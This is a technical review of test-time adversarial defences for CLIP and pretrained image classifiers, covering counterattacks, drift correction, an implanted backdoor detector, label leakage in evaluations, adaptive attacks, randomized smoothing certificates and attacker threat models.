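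Adversarial fine-tuning on a small dataset has worked badly for CLIP. In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) compared several fine-tuned versions on 13 datasets, using ten-step PGD attacks with a budget of 4/255. Ordinary CLIP scored 62.6% on clean images and 0.1% on attacked ones. The best fine-tuned version scored 9.9% on attacked images, but its score on clean images fell to 37.9%.

Large-scale adversarial training does much better. *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports 49.9% accuracy under attack on eight datasets for DeltaCLIP-L, a larger model trained on attacked images from a huge public collection. Few users could afford such training.

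### Counterattack and prompt tuning

Test-time counterattack (TTC), which Xing, Zhao and Sebe published in 2025, uses CLIP's own image encoder to move a suspicious image somewhere else:

1. Add a little random noise to the incoming image and measure how far its embedding moves.
2. If it moves a normal distance, classify the original image. Attacked images tend to move less than clean ones under weak noise.
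3. If it moves unusually little, use PGD to find a second perturbation, usually within 4/255, that takes the embedding as far as possible from where it was.
4. Classify the image with this second perturbation added.

Step 3 maximises ‖*f*(*x* + *δ*) − *f*(*x*)‖, where *f* is the image encoder. This moves the embedding away from *f*(*x*), but not specifically towards the right class. TTC relies on the attacked embedding lying in a small, isolated region, so that leaving that region in almost any direction is an improvement.

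The trigger in step 2 is unreliable. Weaker noise moves attacked images less than clean ones, but Malik and colleagues found that stronger noise moves attacked images much further. When they replaced TTC's trigger with one that uses stronger noise, clean accuracy on their eight datasets rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, and accuracy under attack stayed at about 70%.

Robust test-time prompt tuning (R-TPT), from Sheng and colleagues (2025), changes the text prompt as well as the image. It makes many altered copies of the image, typically 64, and takes one gradient step on the prompt to make the predictions on the copies more confident. It then averages the predictions, giving more weight to copies whose embeddings are close to those of other copies.

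Prompt tuning contributes very little to R-TPT, despite the method's name. In the same experiments by Malik and colleagues, a plain average over the copies gave 55.1% accuracy under attack, a weighted average gave 61.6%, and adding prompt tuning gave 61.9%. R-TPT is therefore best understood as a weighted transformation ensemble.

### Correction along the drift

ATAC, the method of Su and Balogh, also uses altered copies, but it goes beyond their average. It flips the image once and rotates it by 15 and 30 degrees each way, which gives five copies *x*ᵢ. It then measures how each copy's embedding has drifted from the original's:

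*d*ᵢ = *f*(*x*ᵢ) − *f*(*x*), with mean drift *d̄* = (1/5) Σᵢ *d*ᵢ

*c* = (1/5) Σᵢ cos(*d*ᵢ, *d̄*)

The consistency *c* is close to 1 if all the copies drift the same way. Copies of a clean image tend to scatter. Copies of an attacked image tend to drift together, because the flip and the rotations all weaken the perturbation. ATAC corrects the embedding only when the drift is consistent:

*f*′ = *f*(*x*) + 7 *d̄* if *c* > 0.85, and *f*′ = *f*(*x*) otherwise

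The paper prints the drift with the opposite sign, as *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*ᵢ). This is almost certainly a misprint, because adding that difference to the embedding would move it away from the copies and further in the attack's direction.

The factor of 7 matters because an altered copy usually removes only part of the damage. Suppose that an attack makes CLIP classify a horse as a truck, with these invented similarity scores:

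| | Horse | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked image | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Average of the copies | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| After ATAC's correction | 0.45 | 0.16 |

Averaging the copies, as TTE does, still gives "truck". ATAC multiplies the small shift towards "horse" by seven and gets the right answer. (It also rescales the embedding, which divides both scores by the same number.)

*Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents nearly the same method, called DBD, with 31 altered copies instead of five. Averaged over 15 datasets and three attack settings, accuracy under attack was 34.8% when DBD moved the embedding as far as the average copy, and 92.1% when it extrapolated to 2.5 times that distance.

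### An implanted detector

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, borrow a technique from attackers. A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that makes it respond in a chosen way to a particular trigger. Their defence, BaP, implants one whose trigger is the typical effect of an adversarial perturbation:

1. Attack 1,000 ImageNet photographs with PGD and record the average change in the inputs to one layer of CLIP's image encoder.
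2. Keep the part of this change that lies in directions clean images hardly use. This gives the trigger *t*.
3. Choose an output direction *y* that clean images also hardly use.
4. Replace the layer's weights *W* with *W*′ = *W* + *y t*ᵀ / ‖*t*‖².
5. For each incoming image, measure the layer's output along *y* and flag the image if the value exceeds a threshold.

Step 4 works because *W*′*t* = *Wt* + *y*. An input resembling the trigger adds a large amount of *y* to the output, and one at right angles to it adds none. Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of clean calibration images fall below it. BaP is not strictly data-free because it uses calibration images and their attacked versions, although the same settings are used for every dataset.

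BaP then repairs flagged images with three small gradient steps. The first two move the embedding away from its current position, much as TTC does, and the third moves the layer's activations towards those typical of clean images. Most of the gain comes from the first two steps. Wang and colleagues measured 52.3% accuracy under attack with all three steps and 22.3% without the first two.

### What a larger budget does

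The largest comparison of these methods is the 16-dataset table in the September 2026 BaP paper, which doesn't include ATAC. The attacks didn't account for the repairs. The last two columns below are averages over all 16 datasets, calculated from the paper's results for four groups of datasets.

| Defence | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 63.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
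| TTE | 63.2% | 23.7% | 9.0% | 7.5% |
| TTC | 55.0% | 24.5% | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| R-TPT | 63.3% | 51.2% | 35.4% | 30.5% |
| BaP | 61.1% | 52.3% | 42.3% | 22.1% |

At 1/255, BaP and R-TPT are about equally good, and BaP is nearly six times as fast. The larger budget removes most of the gains from TTE and TTC. At that budget, changing the attack from PGD to AutoAttack halves BaP's accuracy, leaves TTC with almost none and makes R-TPT the most accurate. Wang and colleagues used only one part of AutoAttack, a targeted version of its self-adjusting PGD, so the full set of attacks might further lower the accuracies in the last column. TTE's scores at 4/255 are identical for two of the four groups, probably because of a copying error.

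None of these changes required knowledge of the defences. TTC's 24.5% therefore depended heavily on the attack being a short PGD run with a very small perturbation budget.

Even the defence-unaware scores vary between research groups. Liu and colleagues tested TTC with 100-step PGD at 4/255 on ten datasets and measured 27.2%. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) used the same datasets, CLIP architecture, step count and budget, but measured 6.8%. The two groups' results for R-TPT were close, at 38.1% and 37.5%. A new method's reported gain over TTC may therefore depend mostly on which group ran TTC.

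Malik and colleagues tested a defence that only adds strong random noise, up to 48/255 per colour value, to every image. It raised accuracy under a 4/255 attack from almost zero to 60.5%, just below R-TPT's 61.9% on the same eight datasets. Unlike R-TPT, it lowered clean accuracy by about ten points. Since noise alone can restore 60% accuracy, a high score in this kind of test is only weak evidence that a method is robust.

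The gains were small on LLaVA, a larger model that uses CLIP's image encoder to describe pictures in words. Wang and colleagues attacked 100 photographs with two methods designed for such models, at a budget of 16/255, and had a language model score the captions out of 100. BaP raised the score from 21.1 to 24.6 for one attack and from 19.1 to 23.6 for the other, but the captions mostly remained wrong.

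### How an attack reveals the label

Strangely, CLIP with ATAC is more accurate on attacked photographs than on clean ones in Country211, a dataset where the model has to identify each photograph's country from 211 countries and territories. The task is hard, and the defended model gets 16.45% of clean photographs right. After an attack at 4/255, it gets 65.55% right. The defended model therefore misclassified at least 49% of the photographs when they were clean but classified them correctly after the attack.

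The gains are large because the attack uses the true label. Untargeted PGD raises the loss for that label, which moves the image's embedding away from the sentence that names the right country. The embeddings of ATAC's altered copies move part of the way back, and ATAC extends that movement until the embedding points towards the right country, even if CLIP didn't recognise the country in the clean image. Liu and colleagues measured the direction of DBD's correction. It had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the direction from the attacked embedding to the clean one, and about 0.90 with the direction from the attacked embedding to the centre of the true class.

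This effect, called label leakage, can't make a model truly robust. The attacker may always choose a perturbation of zero, so an image that the model misclassifies when clean doesn't count as robust. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed clean accuracy, so ATAC's true robust accuracy on Country211 is at most 16.45%.

Liu and colleagues measured the leakage by changing the label that PGD pushes each image away from. With the true labels, DBD classified about 92% of attacked images correctly on six datasets. They then used CLIP's own prediction for each clean image. DBD's accuracy fell to 66.8%, almost exactly CLIP's clean accuracy of 67.5%, because DBD recovered the label given to PGD even when that label was wrong.

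Su and Balogh recognised the problem in their own method and designed several attacks to vary the amount of leaked information. The first row of the table shows the ordinary attack. The figures are averages over six datasets, on which ATAC's clean accuracy is about 58%.

| Attack on CLIP | CLIP alone | With ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD against the true label, 4/255 | 0.0% | 81.4% |
| Same, with a budget of 127.5/255 | 0.0% | 88.7% |
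| Same, at 4/255, but stopping at the first wrong prediction | 0.0% | 54.1% |
| Moving the embedding without using any label | 10.0% | 37.5% |
| Targeted PGD, towards a chosen wrong class | 0.2% | 35.4% |

Stopping early helps the attacker because the embedding moves a shorter distance from the true class, which makes the drift less consistent. A targeted attack pushes the embedding toward a wrong class and carries less information about the right one. The targeted attack reduced ATAC's accuracy by 46 points, although it was no better at fooling CLIP itself and was not designed to counter ATAC. The drop varied widely across datasets. On STL-10, which has ten easily distinguished classes, ATAC kept 88.2% accuracy, but on CIFAR-100 its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 18.0%.

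Su and Balogh point out that ATAC still matches or beats its competitors under these attacks. But they compare ATAC's scores under these attacks with R-TPT's and TTC's scores under the ordinary untargeted attack, so the comparison doesn't show which method would do best against a targeted one.

The second row is the clearest sign that the test isn't measuring robustness. A budget of 127.5/255 is half the colour range, enough to turn every photograph into the same grey square, yet ATAC scored 88.7%. PGD was attacking CLIP, which it had already fooled, so it didn't search for the grey square. Each further step away from the true label made the image easier for ATAC to classify correctly.

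A milder version of this pattern appears in *ReACT-CLIP*, by Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026). Their method measures how an image's embedding responds to noise and corrects it more strongly if the image looks heavily attacked. Its accuracy on 12 datasets was 58.5% at a budget of 1/255 and 59.8% at 16/255, whereas the best competing method fell from 55.9% to 13.3%. They attacked only images that CLIP had classified correctly, so leakage couldn't push the score above CLIP's clean accuracy. But an attacker with the larger budget can use any perturbation allowed by the smaller one, so true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget. The near-constant accuracy means that the stronger perturbations were easier to recognise and undo, and doesn't show that the method would withstand a determined attacker at 16/255.

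### Attacking ATAC and TTC directly

For a fairer test, Su and Balogh designed two adaptive attacks on ATAC. Both attacks require a gradient through the rule that switches the correction on at *c* = 0.85, so Su and Balogh replaced the abrupt switch with a steep but smooth one. ATAC's other steps are already differentiable. Its rotations are fixed, so the attacker has no randomness to average over.

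One attack, "Avoid", maximises *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) − *c* to fool CLIP without triggering the correction. The other, "Lure", maximises *L*(*f*′(*x* + *δ*), *y*) + *c* to trigger the correction and make the corrected embedding wrong. Similar attacks were built for TTC. The table gives their averages over six datasets at 4/255.

| Defence | PGD on CLIP alone | Avoid | Lure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16.46% | 2.78% | 1.28% |
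| ATAC | 76.67% | 24.25% | 7.21% |

Some of these averages don't match the paper's results for the individual datasets, which average 79.67% for ATAC under ordinary PGD and 7.71% under Lure. The correction doesn't change the main finding that roughly nine tenths of the accuracy ATAC appeared to restore disappeared once the attack accounted for ATAC.

Avoid does worse than Lure because its two aims conflict. Pushing an image far from its true label makes the copies move back together, which raises *c*. A targeted version might reduce this conflict, but Su and Balogh don't report one.

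They describe the remaining 7.21% as nontrivial robustness. That is more than TTC kept, but the attack ran for only ten PGD steps, and gradient attacks often need 100 or more to converge. Lure also keeps rewarding a higher *c* after the correction has switched on, which wastes part of the budget. The attack's pseudocode has the same reversed sign as the ATAC formula. If the attack's code shares this mistake and the defence's code doesn't, the attack was optimising the wrong embedding, and a corrected version could lower robustness further.

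Su and Balogh also count it as an advantage that ATAC is slower to attack. The adaptive attack takes 0.65 seconds per image against ATAC and 0.15 against TTC, but the extra half second is unlikely to deter an attacker.

### How far other papers go

The adaptive test of BaP leaves out half of the defence. Wang and colleagues maximise

*L*(*f*′(*x*), *y*) − *β* · max(0, *p*(*x*) − threshold)

where *f*′ is now CLIP with the implanted detector, *p* is the detector's response and *β* sets how hard the attacker tries to stay unnoticed. With *β* = 0 the attack ignores the detector. They ran ten steps of PGD on ImageNet at a budget of 1/255:

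| *β* | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with BaP | 39.6% | 34.0% | 27.2% | 34.7% |

The attack's loss includes the detector but not the repair. This omission matters only when BaP flags an image, because BaP doesn't repair images that stay below the threshold. When it does repair an image, it changes the pixels in a way the attack didn't account for. A complete attack would also run the three repair steps and maximise the loss on the repaired image, as Lure does for ATAC, and it wouldn't need to evade the detector.

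The table also lists the four settings of *β* separately, and combining them image by image could only lower the accuracy. The 27.2% is therefore a loose upper bound, measured at a quarter of the budget Su and Balogh used.

Kim and Um tested their own defence, MAC. It improves on TTC by counterattacking both the original image and an altered copy, scaling each counterattack to how badly damaged the embedding appears, and averaging the two predictions. MAC scored 45.2% on ten datasets when 100-step PGD attacked CLIP alone at 4/255. Accuracy fell to 17.5% when they included the whole defence in the attack, using EOT for the random alterations and BPDA for the counterattack.

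Their BPDA uses the identity function as its substitute, which may be a poor approximation because MAC chooses its alterations to move the embedding as far as possible. A better gradient could reduce the 17.5% further.

R-TPT's 36.2% in the same table is twice MAC's figure, but this doesn't show that R-TPT is twice as robust, because Kim and Um designed that attack for MAC and only transferred the images to R-TPT. An attack designed for R-TPT would compute the loss through R-TPT's own copies and weights, as with any transformation ensemble.

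Other papers report attacks under the names of adaptive techniques without testing the full defence. Malik and colleagues list an EOT attack among their results, but under their stated protocol they compute perturbations on CLIP before adding any defence. CLIP is deterministic, so EOT would have no randomness to average over.

DeltaCLIP-L relies on large-scale adversarial training and has no extra defence for an attacker to overlook, so its 49.9% comes from an attack on the complete system. That is far above the 7% and 17.5% that ATAC and MAC kept, although the gap is only a rough guide because the tests used different models and datasets.

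### The defenders' case for the unaware attacker

Liu and colleagues justify their main test by arguing that CLIP's weights are public, so an attacker can easily compute perturbations on the original model, while the operator of a service usually keeps its defence private. Malik and colleagues make the same argument for ReACT-CLIP and add that TTC, MAC and several other defences follow the same protocol, which makes their results comparable.

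Even if attackers don't know about the defence, that doesn't justify testing it only against untargeted attacks. An attacker who has never heard of ATAC may still want CLIP to give one particular wrong answer, and would then run a targeted attack, against which ATAC kept 35.4% instead of 81.4%. Another might save time by stopping as soon as CLIP gives any wrong answer. Both are ordinary ways to attack CLIP that require no knowledge of the defence.

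Malik and colleagues offer a further reason in their work on noise. Their new component only decides when to switch on an existing defence, which works on the original image. But, as with DAD's detector, an attacker who can keep the defence switched off only has to fool the base model. BaP lost 12 points to an attack that tried to do this, even though the attack did not account for the repair.

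## Can a pretrained classifier be given a robustness guarantee without retraining?

Robust accuracy measured with an attack may fall when somebody finds a better attack. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem for one kind of perturbation, because it comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the prediction. Later work builds on the version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019).

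### A majority vote over noisy copies

The method is an ensemble over random noise. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to every colour value, runs the base model *f* on the noisy image, and repeats this with many fresh draws. The class with the most votes wins. With infinitely many draws, this defines the smoothed classifier:

*g*(*x*) = the class *c* for which P( *f*(*x* + noise) = *c* ) is largest

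A robustness proof is possible for a majority vote because the vote can only change gradually as the image changes. Gao and colleagues saw this stability as a weakness.

The proof measures a perturbation by its L2 length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, instead of by the largest change to any one colour value. Let *p* be the probability that *f* gives a noisy copy of *x* the winning class. If *p* is above one half, *g* gives the same class to every image closer to *x* than the certified radius

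*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*. This formula treats all the other classes as a single rival. If the runner-up has probability *q*, the radius is (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*)), which is larger when the losing votes are spread over several classes.

The radius comes from the overlap between the noisy copies of *x* and those of an attacked image *x* + *δ*. The two sets of copies form clouds of the same shape, with centres ‖*δ*‖ apart. If ‖*δ*‖ is small compared with *σ*, the clouds overlap almost completely, so the model can't label them very differently.

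The worst case for the defender is a model whose errors all lie in the direction of the attack, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to *δ*. That boundary is Φ⁻¹(*p*) standard deviations from *x*, and the attack moves the cloud ‖*δ*‖/*σ* standard deviations towards it. The original class therefore keeps at least this share of the votes:

Φ( Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖*δ*‖/*σ* )

The share stays above one half as long as ‖*δ*‖ is less than *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*). Cohen and colleagues prove that no other model with the same *p* does worse, so the guarantee holds for a network of any size or design. They also prove that *p* alone can't justify a larger radius, because some model with the same *p* would change its answer just beyond this one.

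### What a radius of 0.58 means

Suppose *σ* is 0.25 and the model labels 99% of the noisy copies "horse". Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so the certified radius is about 0.58. An attacker could change a single colour value by up to 148 levels without altering the prediction. But a perturbation spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image stays within the radius only if it changes each value by at most 0.58/√3072, or about 2.7/255.

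The usual budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1.74, three times this radius. A guarantee covering all of them with *σ* = 0.25 would require the model to misclassify no more than about two noisy copies in a trillion. With *σ* = 1, it could misclassify up to 4%, but that much noise hides most of the picture.

### Sampling and its cost

Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then count how often the classifier picks that class on 100,000 new copies. From this count they calculate a lower bound on *p* that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is above one half, they put it into the formula; otherwise, the procedure abstains. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of unlucky sampling.

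If 9,900 of 10,000 copies receive the same label, for example, the lower bound is about 0.987 and the radius is 0.55 instead of 0.58. Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius, because a larger sample might have included some errors. These are the limits for *σ* = 0.25:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 |
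| 100,000 | 0.95 |

Each noisy copy takes one forward pass. With 100,000 copies, certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Prediction without a radius is much faster. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph, but the system abstained on 12% of photographs, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops networks with deterministic guarantees, argues that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate takes many more noisy copies of the input. The claim about copies seems overstated, because with 100,000 copies and *σ* = 0.25, reducing the failure chance from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest possible radius only from 0.95 to 0.91. Deterministic guarantees of this kind also require a specially designed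 network, so they don't help someone who already has an ordinary classifier.

### Why the classifier needs a denoiser

Noise with *σ* = 0.25 typically changes each colour value by dozens of levels. Its L2 length on a CIFAR-10 image is about 14, or 24 times the radius in the example. An ordinary classifier isn't trained on such noisy images, so it labels them unreliably and *p* is low. Cohen and colleagues solved this by training their classifiers on noisy images, which a defender without training data can't do.

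The standard measure here is certified accuracy, the share of test images classified correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, applied smoothing to a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and got a certified accuracy of only 4% at radius 0.5. They then put a denoiser *D* in front of the classifier, so that each vote came from *f*(*D*(*x* + noise)). The proof still applies because the denoiser and classifier together can be treated as one function.

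The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise of a known strength, not an adversarial perturbation of unknown form. A poor denoiser lowers certified accuracy but doesn't make the certificates false. DiffPure also adds and removes noise, but it offers no such guarantee because it doesn't compute a certified radius from the votes.

Salman and colleagues tried two objectives for training the denoiser. One makes the denoised image match the clean image pixel by pixel. The other makes the fixed classifier give both images the same label, which leaves artefacts in the image but gives higher certified accuracy. Combining the two raised the ResNet-50's certified accuracy from 4% to 33%. When they treated the classifier as hidden and trained the denoiser with a substitute, it reached 31%. They also certified predictions from four commercial image-recognition services, including Google's and Amazon's,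 using 100 noisy copies per image to limit the cost.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a public diffusion model:

1. Find the diffusion step *t* whose noise level matches the smoothing noise, so that *σ*² = (1 − *a*ₜ)/*a*ₜ.
2. Add noise to the image and multiply the result by √*a*ₜ, the scale the diffusion model expects.
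3. Run the diffusion network once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate, then repeat steps 2 to 4 with new noise and count the votes.

Running the usual sequence of denoising steps would be much slower and less accurate than a single pass, because each step adds fresh noise and the model starts to add details that weren't in the original image. A sampler that adds no fresh noise did better than a single pass. At *σ* = 1, it raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it ran the diffusion network 35 times per copy.

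### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

Two 2025 papers reran the diffusion method and tried to improve it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues) fine-tuned the classifier, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev) chose the noise level separately for each image. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, using the best noise level tested for each radius.

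| System | Classifier retrained? | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Yes | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Salman and colleagues | No | 33% | 14% | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | No | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| Same method, rerun by Sun and colleagues | No | 64.4% | 52.4% | 24.0% |
| Same method, rerun by Hedayatnia and colleagues | No | 62% | 54% | 30% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, fine-tuned | Yes | 74% | 64% | 40% |

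The 71.1% was 14 points above the best earlier result, which came from methods that had trained their classifiers for smoothing. Some of the improvement came from a much stronger classifier, which scored 88.6% on clean images without the defence. With the defence, clean accuracy was 82.8% at *σ* = 0.25 and 60.0% at *σ* = 1.

The reruns are lower at radius 0.5 partly because neither included *σ* = 0.25, the best setting for that radius. The number of copies sampled per image also matters. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certified 45.3% at radius 0.75 with 100,000 copies per image, while Sun and colleagues certified 35.3% with 10,000. At *σ* = 0.25, an image can be certified at that radius with about 100 wrong votes in 100,000, but only three in 10,000.

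Hedayatnia and colleagues trace the remaining errors to the denoiser, whose output is the clean image plus *σ* times the error in its noise estimate. They fine-tuned the classifier on noise chosen, much as in PGD, to make it misclassify the denoised image. This raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 62% to 74%, while fine-tuning on random noise reached 68%. With only 100 test photographs, each figure has a standard error of four to five points, so the advantage over random noise is uncertain. Both methods need labelled training images.

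Weak noise works better at small radii and strong noise at large ones. To make one system work at both, Sun and colleagues trained a second network to choose the noise level *σ* for each image. An attacker might change that choice, so they also smoothed the second network and certified only the radius within which both the choice and the prediction stay the same. With the classifier unchanged, this gave 54.6% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, ten points less than a fixed *σ* of 0.5. At radius 2.0 it gave 15.6%, while the fixed setting certified nothing. A defender who knows which radius matters would do better with fixed noise.

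For an unchanged classifier, the 2022 results therefore remain close to the best. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) still uses them as a leading baseline on ImageNet. It also measured their computing time at 25.6 minutes per photograph, compared with 3.0 minutes for smoothing without a diffusion model.

Several recent methods try to reduce this computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with an analytic approximation and reports a nearly tenfold speed-up. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples are enough with minimal loss, although large radii still cannot be certified with few samples. *RRISE* (2026) trains a network to predict the outcome of the vote in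 one pass and uses a calibration set to make the prediction conservative. Such calibration normally gives a guarantee that holds on average over similar inputs, which is weaker than a separate guarantee for each image.

### The denoiser's training data

Salman and colleagues trained their denoisers on images from the same dataset as the classifier they were protecting, but needed no human labels. The diffusion models that Carlini and colleagues used were also trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as DiffPure's usually are.

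The classifier's training data also affects certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, a classifier pretrained on a much larger image collection reached 63.0% certified accuracy, compared with 55.7% for one trained only on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning the CIFAR-10-only classifier on denoised CIFAR-10 images raised its certified accuracy to 63.8%.

For CLIP, a general-purpose generator can replace a specialised one. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) uses a text-to-image model as the denoiser and adapts it with a few synthetic images, so the defender needs no real images from the task. It reports better robustness, including provable robustness, than earlier methods that used the full training data. The generator was itself trained on a large image collection, but it can be reused for many tasks.

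### Adding flips and crops

Since the proof works for any base function, *f* can itself be a flip-and-crop ensemble. Pérez and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with two ResNet-18 models, one trained on noisy images and one trained with SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial training. They measured the average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. At *σ* = 0.5, the ensemble raised this average by about 10% for the first model and 7% for the second, in relative terms. Certified accuracy also rose at every radius and at all three noise levels tested.

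Gradient masking can't explain these gains, because certification doesn't use an attack. A likely reason is that averaging several views makes the model's predictions on noisy copies more consistent, which raises *p*. But both models had trained on noisy images, so the experiment doesn't show whether flips and crops would help an unchanged classifier behind a denoiser. Each extra view also adds a forward pass for every noisy copy, so with three extra views, 100,000 noisy copies take 400,000 passes.

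### Why attacks can't lower the result, and what it leaves out

A certificate covers every perturbation within its radius, so better attacks can't reduce certified accuracy. Only unlucky sampling or a mistake in the proof or code could make a certificate false. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, apart from that small sampling risk, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

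The lower bound can be very low. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 1.75 is just enough to cover every perturbation within the usual budget of 8/255. Sun and colleagues measured 7.3% certified accuracy at that radius for an unchanged classifier with a diffusion denoiser. The best adversarially trained models keep about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but without a proof. The smoothed system's true robust accuracy may be far above 7.3%, since the certificate must also cover many perturbations outside the per-pixel budget.

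The difference is even greater on ImageNet, where a photograph has 150,528 colour values and a perturbation of 4/255 on every value has an L2 length of 6.1. A perturbation with L2 length 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by a third of a level. Image files store only whole levels, so an attacker within this radius can change at most about 11% of the values, by one level each.

A certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, so a wrong label can have a large certified radius. The guarantee also applies to the ideal vote over infinitely many copies, whereas a real system uses a limited number. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can stay within the radius and bring the vote close to a tie, so that the real system often abstains. These abstentions aren't wrong answers, but they could make the system unusable.

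Rotating a photograph or altering its lighting, for example, can change the image by an L2 distance far larger than these radii while leaving the subject obvious. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) develops a separate certificate for changes in meaningful features and tests it on photographs of faces. It measures the radius in a different geometry, so its results aren't directly comparable with L2 certificates.

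## Which attackers do these defences stop in practice?

A certificate holds whatever the attacker knows, but most test-time defences don't have one, so their protection depends on the attacker. The table lists four kinds of attacker, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Attacker | What they have | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses images | A public model, perhaps the base model itself | Submit images that fool the public model |
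| Sends queries | The same access as any user | Submit many inputs and adjust them to the scores or labels that come back |
| Knows the defence | All its parts and weights, but not its future random draws | Compute gradients through the whole system |
| Has full access | The random draws as well | Check in advance that an image will work |

The order is only rough, since someone who sends queries may also have a public model.

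### Attackers who reuse images

Test-time defences, especially those for CLIP, usually look best against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. The gain is smaller when the base model is already robust. For example, when AutoAttack did not account for the defence, the latent ensemble of Lao and colleagues raised an adversarially trained ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.1% to 49.8%.

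In those tests the attacker had the exact base model. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) studied an attacker who instead has the training images, trains a substitute network on them and attacks that network. In a stronger version, the attacker first labels the images by querying the defended system, so that the substitute learns to imitate it. They tested nine recent defences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes). On each dataset, seven of the nine improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network, even against the attack where they helped most.

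Random transformations did poorly on CIFAR-10. Mahmood and colleagues rebuilt the Barrage of Random Transforms with one, four, seven or ten transformations. Against attackers with at most three quarters of the training data, the first three versions did about as well as no defence. The version with ten mostly did worse, probably because it classified only about 48% of clean images correctly. Against an attacker with all the training data, every version gained at least 12 points over no defence. The barrage did better on Fashion-MNIST, but the version with six transformations lost 15 points of clean accuracy. All versions needed retraining.

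Random resizing and padding, combined with a retrained final classifier, gave no clear improvement on CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST. A defence based on JPEG compression gained at most 13.8 points on CIFAR-10, but on Fashion-MNIST it generally did worse than no defence.

Both defences that did well on CIFAR-10 can reject an image as suspicious. One combines several retrained networks that must all agree. It gained up to 66.7 points but lost 17 points of clean accuracy. The other compares the model's scores on noisy copies of the image and needs no retraining. It gained 19.3 points on average on CIFAR-10, but only 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST.

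These results are much less encouraging than those for CLIP, even though this attacker never sees the target network. One possible reason is that a perturbation that fools a network it wasn't made for still works after a change of model, so a small change to the image is less likely to stop it.

### Attackers who send queries

An attacker can work without gradients by changing the image slightly, comparing the new score with the old one, and keeping the changes that make the correct class less likely. Adding weak random noise to every incoming image disrupts this comparison. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.5 colour levels. On CIFAR-10, the noise made the margin between the top two classes vary by about 0.04 from one query to the next.

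If a nudge lowers the true margin by 0.001, the attacker would have to send both images about 3,200 times and average the answers to reduce the random error in the comparison to that size. Eight times is enough for a larger nudge that lowers the margin by 0.02.

Byun and colleagues tested added noise as a defence against six attacks on 250 ImageNet photographs, with up to 20,000 queries each. The noise cut the average success rate from 87.9% to 10.0% and lowered clean accuracy only from 76.1% to 75.5%. Returning only labels, without scores, would not have been enough, since one attack that needs only labels succeeded 99.6% of the time without the noise and 8.4% with it.

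Such weak noise hides information the attacker needs while searching for a perturbation, but it doesn't remove a finished one. Malik and colleagues found that noise of up to 4/255 gave CLIP no useful protection against reused adversarial images, while much stronger noise helped a lot.

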